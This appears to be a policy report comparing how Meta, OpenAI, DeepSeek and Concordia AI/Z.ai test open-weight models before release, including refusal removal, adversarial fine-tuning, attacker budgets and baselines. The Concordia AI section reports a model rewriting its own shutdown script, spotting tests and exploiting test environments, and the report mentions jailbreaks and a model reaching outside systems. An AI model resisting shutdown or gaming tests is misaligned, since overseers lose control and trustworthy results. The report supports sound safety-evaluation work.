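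The Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer. In the sections on assessing and reducing risk, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations but does not specify which version it will test, or mention fine-tuning or removing refusals. It says its safeguards take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy", which could cover open weights but does not commit it to any particular test. The Preparedness Framework still applies, so these omissions are not evidence that OpenAI has stopped using fine-tuning in its tests.

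OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Treating models this way is a good rule for open weights, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's decision unless it publishes the thresholds METR asked for.

Some of OpenAI's other safeguards make sense only for hosted models. For example, it considers monitoring after release better than testing before release for dealing with harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. The framework therefore leaves a gap on manipulation for open-weight models, and choosing a better checkpoint to test would not fill it.

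The 2025 framework also drew criticism from an outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough to protect against misuse. The review expressed only mild concern about misuse of models that a company hosts, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. Neither reason applies well to open weights.

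According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing.

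| | Meta's framework, April 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version to test | Usually one from before safety measures; for cybersecurity, also the base model | Not specified |
| Removing refusals | Optional | Not specified; part of the 2025 Preparedness Framework |
| Fine-tuning before an open-weight release | Firm commitment to train the model in dangerous fields | Not specified; an example in the 2025 Preparedness Framework |
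| Attackers | Include people who retrain the model; no budget | Range from novices to experts; no budget |
| What blocks release | Risk still above moderate after safeguards | Risk still above the acceptable level after safeguards |

### A baseline that does not move

Both companies define at least some dangers against a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that help novices meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021. Meta counts only catastrophic outcomes that people could not already cause with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI".

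A fixed baseline matters for open weights because the usual baseline for marginal risk rises with every release. Against a 2021 baseline, a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon still counts as dangerous, no matter how many similar models are available. Neither company has explained how it would treat a model that looks dangerous against the fixed baseline but adds little marginal risk.

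### When a promise has legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law does not specify whether they must test the released model, a base model or a fine-tuned version. But if a developer commits in its framework to testing a particular version, the law requires it to keep that commitment.

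A developer that promises to fine-tune every open-weight model takes on a duty that a competitor with vaguer wording avoids, which gives developers an incentive to be vague. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, while its more specific advice on fine-tuning is in the Preparedness Framework. Keeping the two separate lets OpenAI try stricter tests without making each one a legal obligation, but it also makes those tests easier to drop.

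The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at least 13 times as many as gpt-oss-120b probably used. It therefore would probably not have covered gpt-oss-120b, which underwent the best-documented worst-case test of an open-weight model.

The EU Code, which OpenAI and Mistral AI have signed, goes further in specifying which version to test. Meta has not signed it, so its clearest promise on the subject is in its own framework.

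### Muse Glimmer, outside the framework

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, on August 10, 2026. It is small enough to run on a laptop. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model.

The commitment to train a more dangerous version did not apply to Muse Glimmer, because Meta's framework covers only "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged capable of contributing to a catastrophe. According to Muse Glimmer's model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model does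 not meet the definition because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark.

Meta assessed the risks anyway and rated them moderate or lower in all three areas. For cybersecurity and loss of control, it inferred the rating from that of Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model that had received the same one. That inference is reasonable for the models as released. But Muse Spark 1.0 was a hosted model when Meta assessed it for the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, and Meta's framework requires cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning only for open weights and services that allow fine-tuning. A moderate rating for a hosted model may therefore be weak evidence of what attackers could make by retraining a weaker model.

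For chemistry and biology, Meta tested the model directly.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
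| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size, weaker than larger open-weight models, and unlikely to make new threats possible. The scores mostly support this. Kimi K3 scored higher on all six tests, and Gemma 4 scored higher on four. But Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came within two points of Kimi K3 at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For that skill, ease of use may matter more than the remaining difference in ability.

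The model card does not mention malicious fine-tuning. Muse Glimmer's scores on virology and human pathogens are close to those the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b got a year earlier, although the test conditions may have differed. So a model outside Meta's definition of "Frontier AI" can have roughly the knowledge that OpenAI considered worth a full worst-case study in 2025. Meta broke no promise, but a definition based on the strongest models excludes small ones that many more people can run and alter.

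### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta encourages developers to fine-tune the model and names software they can use, so modified versions are an intended result of the release.

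Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". That training should make the released model refuse harmful requests more often, but an attacker could probably undo it by fine-tuning.

The more important claim is that Muse Spark Open met Meta's thresholds for release. By October, Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so their wording may have changed since April. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It does not mention training the model in dangerous fields or give any score for a modified version, so readers cannot tell from the announcement alone whether Meta kept its April promise.

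Meta also could not use Thinking Machines' simple argument for Inkling by pointing to other American models, because it presented Muse Spark Open as the strongest open-weight model from the United States. It could have argued that Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 were already as dangerous, but the announcement contains no such comparison.

Meta wrote that a full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open would be "available soon". Its April framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which may allow a short delay. But by the time outsiders could read the report, anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them.

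## DeepSeek's release policy and the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it will keep publishing open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, it released a 12-page summary of the internal policy it will use to decide which models qualify. In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI had published an assessment of a DeepSeek model and, with Z.ai, a framework for open-weight releases. The framework sets a stricter standard for which version to test than DeepSeek's policy appears to.

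### Separate approval for the weights

DeepSeek offers models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each form of release needs its own approval, so a model cleared for hosting does not automatically qualify for publication of its weights.

DeepSeek's release policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release make the risk acceptable. The most detailed account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

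DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it a tier in each area. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek does not consider a model's overall ranking.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessments |
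| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a no-guardrail evaluation, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red-line analysis estimates how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

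The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them. This independence helps, but the people who vote on a release still work for DeepSeek, which wants to release the model.

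### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek trains a new model and scores it out of 100 in each area. All the numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 62 | 85 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 64 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 30 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 38 | 50 | 68 | L1 |

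The new model averages 54.5, slightly below the strongest open-weight model's 56.75. If DeepSeek graded models by their average, this one would be in L1. Grading each area separately shows that it is as good at hacking as the best closed model.

DeepSeek could still approve the model for its hosted service, where it can filter requests and watch for abuse. To publish the weights, it would have to meet the L2 conditions for biology and document a safety margin for hacking. If it found no such margin, it could publish an earlier version, but that version might be only a round of post-training away from the dangerous one, as GLM-5.2 was from GLM-5.3. It could also try to remove the hacking ability, but doing so could ruin the model for ordinary programming.

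A real case would be less tidy, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and not on fixed numerical limits.

### What the no-guardrail evaluation leaves in place

In the no-guardrail evaluation, DeepSeek tests the model again with the hosted service's filters switched off. People who download the weights do not get these filters. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) both report that every model intended for open-weight release must undergo this test in all four areas. 程 lists the test only among the L2 conditions. If 程 is right, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model without it.

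On either reading, switching off the filters does not remove the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. The test therefore covers the released model as an ordinary person would run it at home, not what an attacker could turn it into. None of the press accounts mentions removing refusals or fine-tuning the model. DeepSeek's staff may do both, since the public document only summarizes the internal policy, but the company has not publicly promised to do either.

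The omission could change a model's tier. Suppose the invented model scores 64 in biology with its refusals removed, but the released version refuses a quarter of the questions and gets no credit for them. The released version would score 48, well below the strongest open-weight model's 60, and the model would move from L2 to L1. DeepSeek would then not have to do a red-line analysis or get the committee's approval for biology, although anyone could recover the higher score by removing the refusals.

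At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. It would be hard to know whether a safeguard will hold up without trying to undo it, so this rule is a good reason to fine-tune the model. But the rule applies only after DeepSeek has assigned the tier, and the model's refusals may already have kept it out of L2.

DeepSeek's question about what a model tends to do raises a similar problem. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for people who use the released model as it is, but an attacker can train the inclination in, and it can also appear by accident. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas.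 A reassuring result may therefore not hold for versions that other people fine-tune.

### When rival models improve

The boundaries between DeepSeek's tiers move whenever another developer releases a stronger model. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 at 61.1% in September on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits. If DeepSeek used that test alone, a model scoring 50% would have moved from L2 in July to L1 in September without any change in its hacking ability.

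L3 also moves as the frontier advances. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. If DeepSeek stays that far behind, its models will seldom reach L3, so DeepSeek's strictest rule will seldom apply. However, a model that trails overall could still reach L3 in a single area.

程 reports that DeepSeek records both the risk a release adds by itself and its contribution to the cumulative risk. Red lines also give DeepSeek a check that need not change as competitors' models improve, but the red-line analysis is mandatory only from L2 upwards. As open-weight models improve, L1 will include models that DeepSeek would once have had to examine much more closely. Requiring the analysis for L1 models too would fix this.

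Outsiders will be able to check only part of the process. In each model card, DeepSeek will confirm that it carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain its decision to release the model, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

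### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813

DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and its payment to Concordia AI was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. One possible conflict of interest remains, because Concordia AI also works with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.

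The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran them with and without additional guardrails, using standard benchmarks and attempts to bypass the safeguards. It had only black-box access through an API, so it could send requests and read the answers but not change the weights. The tests therefore did not include a version with its refusals removed or one fine-tuned for malicious use.

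Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help troubleshoot laboratory work. Under DeepSeek's new policy, these results would probably put the model in L1 in every area.

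When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but the downloaded weights don't include them.

In tests of loss of control, the model without guardrails rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI urges caution about these results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, which may have affected its behaviour. The model also sometimes looked for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task.

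Concordia AI checked its records for refusals that could have distorted the capability scores. This is good practice and can show an evaluator which low scores to distrust, but it cannot show what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused. These results don't show whether V4 Pro 0813 would still trail its rivals if an attacker removed its refusals and trained it further.

### A stricter standard from the same organisation

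In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues reject the approach Concordia AI had to take with black-box access. They write that evaluators should assess a model's dangerous abilities against what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning it, "not against the model as released". They consider worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights. Tse also co-wrote the DeepSeek assessment, which could not meet either standard.

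The framework accompanies a general framework, now in version 2.0, that Concordia AI developed with Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the general framework to a range of models. It used red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. It assessed risk based on where people use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities make the harm possible. Liu and colleagues updated that report in February 2026, and the open-weight models they listed were the published, post-trained versions, such as Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905.

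Tse and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines and also consider how well society could withstand and recover from the harm. They argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them all. Their method relies on an overall judgement, with no numerical cut-off. The same model might be acceptable in a society with strong cyber defences but not in one without them. This distinction is hard to apply to published weights because people in either society can download them.

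Simulated tampering only raises the lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues make one technical error in the framework when they write that such tampering gives a tighter upper bound.

### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What they can do with published weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
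| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents and other systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team |

Morris, who retrained gpt-oss-20b on eight chips, would count as a skilled developer. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a seven-figure budget and experience in reinforcement learning, was at least a professional team. Tse and colleagues do not give a budget for any of the groups.

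The top group makes the standard extremely hard to meet. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, so the framework, taken literally, would have required Z.ai to estimate in June how dangerous GLM-5.3 would be in August. A stated budget would make the task easier, because a developer could simulate what $100,000 or $1 million of further training would achieve.

### Three release zones

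| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service |
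| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The definition of the green zone is clearer than DeepSeek's tiers about which version to test. A developer that has tested only the released version cannot know that a maliciously fine-tuned one is acceptable. By contrast, a model can qualify for DeepSeek's L1 simply by being weaker than another open-weight model.

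The yellow zone is harder to apply because restrictions on access end when the developer publishes the weights. Before publishing them, the developer needs new evidence that altered versions are safe enough or that defenders have used the delay to prepare.

Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai. The example would be more persuasive if Z.ai had published results from testing a fine-tuned version, which the framework calls necessary.

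### How much testing marginal risk calls for

Tse and colleagues propose that developers compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, then scale the precautions to the result. A model that surpasses the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance. They consider simplified tests and self-regulation enough for a model well below that level.

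This saves effort on weak models, but closed models are an imperfect baseline because their safeguards may keep attackers from using their full capabilities. An open-weight model that matches them could therefore give attackers a lot of new help. It is also unclear how far behind a model must be to count as "well below". GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in cybersecurity but could still build working exploits.

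As checks on this comparison, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, post-training, tools or form of release. They also recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of small increases in risk has become a large one.

Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. In Concordia AI's own shutdown tests, however, the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails, which is at least weak evidence that publishing weights might increase the risk. DeepSeek's policy includes loss of control, which is the more cautious choice.

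### Whether any of this is binding

The framework is voluntary. Tse and colleagues present it as recommendations rather than definitive answers, and helping to write it does not commit Z.ai to testing its next model this way. DeepSeek's policy is a set of rules the company has adopted for itself, with its own committee to enforce them. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from the general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek has therefore adopted some of the same ideas about which outcomes are unacceptable, but apparently not the requirement to test what an attacker could make from the weights.

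## The cases compared: which attacker, which version, which baseline

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to choose which version to test, what kind of attacker to assume and what baseline to compare against. Developers have made these choices very differently.

| Case | Version tested | Attacker budget | Baseline | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b-base, by Jack Morris | Recovered base model, with no test of dangerous capabilities | About $2,300 of chip time | None | None, because the original weights were already public |
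| gpt-oss-120b, by OpenAI | Refusal-removed and capability-maximised | Seven figures for computing power | o3, and rival open models without the same fine-tuning | Contributed to the decision to publish |
| Inkling, by Thinking Machines | Refusal-removed | No figure | Existing open-weight models | Supported publication |
| GLM-5.3, by Z.ai | Apparently only the released model | No figure | GLM-5.2 and leading closed models | Two-week delay |
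| GLM-5.3, by Anthropic | Released and refusal-removed | Roughly $4,400 | Claude Mythos Preview | None, because it came a month after release |
| Muse Glimmer, by Meta | Apparently only the released model | No figure | Other open-weight models | Supported publication |
| Meta's framework | Trained further in dangerous fields | No figure | What people can do without general-purpose AI | Blocks release if the risk stays above moderate |
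| DeepSeek's policy | Released model without hosted filters | No figure | Strongest open-weight and leading closed models | Sets the conditions for release |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | After adversarial fine-tuning | Four types of attacker, no figures | Existing tools and closed models | Advice only |

OpenAI is the only developer here that described its assumed attacker in numbers before release. No developer here reports fine-tuning rival open models the same way as its own. Even testing a modified version is rare. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

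### A rule with a stated budget

Instead of always testing the same kind of checkpoint, a developer can fix the attacker's budget and look for the most dangerous version it would buy. Let B be the budget and m any way of modifying or using the weights, including fine-tuning, tools and repeated attempts. The worst recoverable capability is then:

C(B) = the highest score over all m that cost at most B

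Leaving the weights unchanged uses none of the attacker's budget, so the released model is always one of the candidates. The recovered base model is another, and it matters only if it scores highest. C(B) can't fall as the budget B grows, because an attacker with a larger budget still has every option that was available with a smaller one.

Marginal risk needs the same calculation for models that people can already download:

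added capability = C(B) for the new model − C(B) for the best existing open model

The best existing model here is the one that scores highest after modification. It may not be the one with the best published scores, because some models gain more from extra training than others.

A strict rule would allow publication only if C(B) is below a danger threshold in every risk area. A more permissive rule would also allow publication when C(B) is above the threshold, if the added capability is small.

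Any measured C(B) is a lower bound, so the measured added capability is a difference between two lower bounds and can be too high or too low. If an evaluator measures a score of 62 for a new model that could reach 70, and 60 for an old model that could reach 61, the measured difference is two points and the true difference is nine.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer gives a new model a test of dangerous biology, scored out of 100, and considers the model too dangerous to release if it scores 60 or more. The scores and costs below are invented.

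| Version tested | Cost to an attacker | New model | Best existing open model | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | $0 | 20 | Not tested | Publish |
| Recovered base | $2,000 | 35 | Not tested | Publish |
| Refusals removed | $5,000 | 55 | 50 | Publish |
| Refusals removed, then trained in biology | $400,000 | 62 | 60 | Withhold |

Only the most expensive version changes whether the developer can publish the model. The developer can publish if it assumes an attacker with $50,000, for whom C(B) is 55, but not if it assumes one with $500,000, for whom C(B) is 62. The recovered base model doesn't affect C(B) for any attacker with at least $5,000, because the version with refusals removed scores higher.

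The baseline matters just as much. The new model scores 62 after biology training, and the existing model scores 60 with the same training, so a fair comparison shows an increase of two points. Without that training the existing model scores 50, and using that score as the baseline makes the increase look like 12 points. A developer willing to accept an increase of five points would then withhold a model that it would have published after the fair comparison.

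The small difference doesn't make the new model safe, since anyone with $400,000 could already reach the threshold using the old one. A larger budget can make the new model look more dangerous under one rule and less dangerous under the other. Between $5,000 and $400,000, its score rises from 55 to 62, but its lead over the old one falls from five points to two.

A two-point lead is also hard to measure. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points. Reducing the error to one point would take nearly 4,800 questions, or fewer if both models answer the same ones and tend to make the same mistakes. Some tests in OpenAI's study had only about 100 questions, so a rule that depends on small differences needs much larger tests than developers now use.

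### Why test the worst recoverable model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, Casper and colleagues, Tse and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute all support testing open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls for additional testing before an open-weight release. The basic argument is that the attacker decides which version to use, and the developer cannot take the weights back if it guessed wrong.

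Casper and colleagues also argue that without common tests of modified models, developers can do well on evaluations by adding superficial safeguards. In the example, more refusal training might lower the released model's score from 20 to 5, but an attacker with $5,000 would still get 55. Filtering the training data might lower the 55 and the 62 as well. The two safeguards could look equally good in a test of the released model, but the one that attackers cannot cheaply undo would look better in a test of the worst recoverable model.

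### How large the budget should be

One objection is that the budget has no natural limit, so any figure looks arbitrary. Thinking Machines supports this kind of testing but concedes in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* that the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk is "poorly understood".

However, B has a practical upper limit, which is the cost of getting the same ability without the new weights. Above that limit, the release no longer matters much to that attacker. Below it, a developer can report scores at several budgets. If the score barely changes between $5,000 and $500,000, the exact choice of B is unimportant, but if it rises steeply, readers need to know where. Thinking Machines also wants researchers to find out whether results at small training budgets can predict results at larger ones, which would make the upper end of the range much cheaper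 to estimate.

Choosing a realistic budget still requires some idea of who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that most were vague about the attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Others used terms such as "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic gave the clearest description, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power.

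Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior knowledge of the dangerous field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny group | An institution with at least 100 members |
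| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, specialised facilities |
| Money | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months |

The tiers for money are based on what real attacks cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. A budget of $1 million would exceed the full cost of nearly all these plots, but Aum Shinrikyo shows a non-state group can spend far more. These figures are a rough guide to B, since attackers must also pay for materials, travel and people.

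Two of Zhang's example attackers show why a single profile isn't enough. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has less than $1,000, several months and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million and about a week. Neither can change a model's weights, a skill Zhang gives only to the top two technical tiers, but both could download a version someone else had changed.

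A developer should therefore consider the person who modifies the model separately from the person who uses it. The fine-tuning budget in the test should match that of the best-resourced group likely to publish a modified version, which may be an honest company. The number of attempts, the tools and the laboratory skill should match those of whoever might use that version to do harm. For the microbiologist, that could mean testing a version that cost $400,000 to make, with only a few attempts at each laboratory problem. Zhang asks whether five or 100 attempts better represent an attacker, and under this approach the answer depends on the user's time and money.

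Budgets also have to allow for falling prices. If the cost of a training run halved every year, the $400,000 version in the example would cost $100,000 two years after release, and the weights would still be available.

Zhang's profiles are a proposal from a master's project, and no developer has shown that they improve a test. The six attributes can be combined in 12,500 ways, so evaluators would have to choose a few, and Zhang doesn't specify which ones should decide a release. But Zhang writes that evaluators who assume different attackers are "measuring a delta against a different zero", and stating the profile would at least make their results easier to compare.

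### The cost and danger of the tests

Worst-case testing could burden small developers heavily. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid making work harder for the rest of the open-weight community.

Most companies that can train a capable model can afford the first step, since removing refusals is cheap even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. A small developer could remove refusals from its own model, compare it with existing open models whose refusals have also been removed, and stop if its model is far behind in every dangerous field. The expensive parts are training data in those fields and tests that need expert graders, and developers could share both. But small models shouldn't get an automatic exemption, as Muse Glimmer's biology scores show.

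Worst-case testing also creates the version of the model that people worry about. If someone stole or leaked that version, the safety test would have caused the danger. OpenAI kept its altered gpt-oss weights private.

Theft of the altered weights is least dangerous when the developer publishes the original weights, because outsiders can then try to make the same version themselves. It is most dangerous when the developer withholds the original weights because of the test results, since the dangerous version may then have no equivalent outside the company. Developers can reduce the risk by training on isolated machines, giving few people access and deleting the altered weights afterwards. They can still publish the scores and the approximate cost. Some risk of theft remains, but without the test, outsiders would be the first to find out what the weights make possible.

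### Capability is not harm

A score of 62 on a biology test doesn't measure how many more attacks a release would cause. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that AI companies use capability as a substitute for risk, while other industries estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an open-weight model.

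Experiments with people can come closer. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices using several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only ordinary internet search. But even this trial measured answers to questions, not success in a laboratory, and such trials are much slower than automated tests. The worst recoverable score is therefore most useful for deciding which models need a human trial before release.

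Developers can't simply wait for evidence of real harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are improving quickly. This is true of the most capable new models, which haven't been available long enough to have much of a record. But years without serious misuse of an older model would be some evidence that its threshold was too strict.

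The right threshold also depends on society's defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that improving them could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

### What too much caution would cost

Tse and colleagues want stricter testing but also defend open weights, as do Özcan and colleagues. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and run it without sending private data elsewhere. Security teams can use it on their own systems. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of global GDP, though they acknowledge that evidence on open-weight AI is limited.

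Assuming an unrealistically large attacker budget could sacrifice these benefits for little added safety. If a developer assumed every attacker had $10 million and a team of experts, almost any strong model might fail. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the effects are hard to put a price on, so developers can't rely on it to balance these benefits against safety.

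However, a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release, which is a good reason for caution when a score is close to the threshold. It doesn't justify withholding models that score well below the threshold under a realistic budget, and testing the worst recoverable version lets a developer release those models with more confidence.

### How small increases add up

In the invented example, the new model adds only two points to what people can already do. If the developer publishes it, the next model will be compared with a baseline of 62. After ten such releases, the best open model would score 80, and each developer could truthfully say that its model had added only two points.

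The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" and rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a basis for approving new ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to developers often being unclear about which baseline they mean. Some compare a model with a world without modern AI, and others compare it with the most dangerous models already available.

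Many companies keep the option of using the more permissive comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment.

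OpenAI and Anthropic defended the practice on the grounds that strict safeguards achieve little if a similar model is available without them. OpenAI added that it would relax its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would still protect its model better than the competitor did. This argument is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model that adds no risk beyond what is already available gives up its benefits without preventing any harm.

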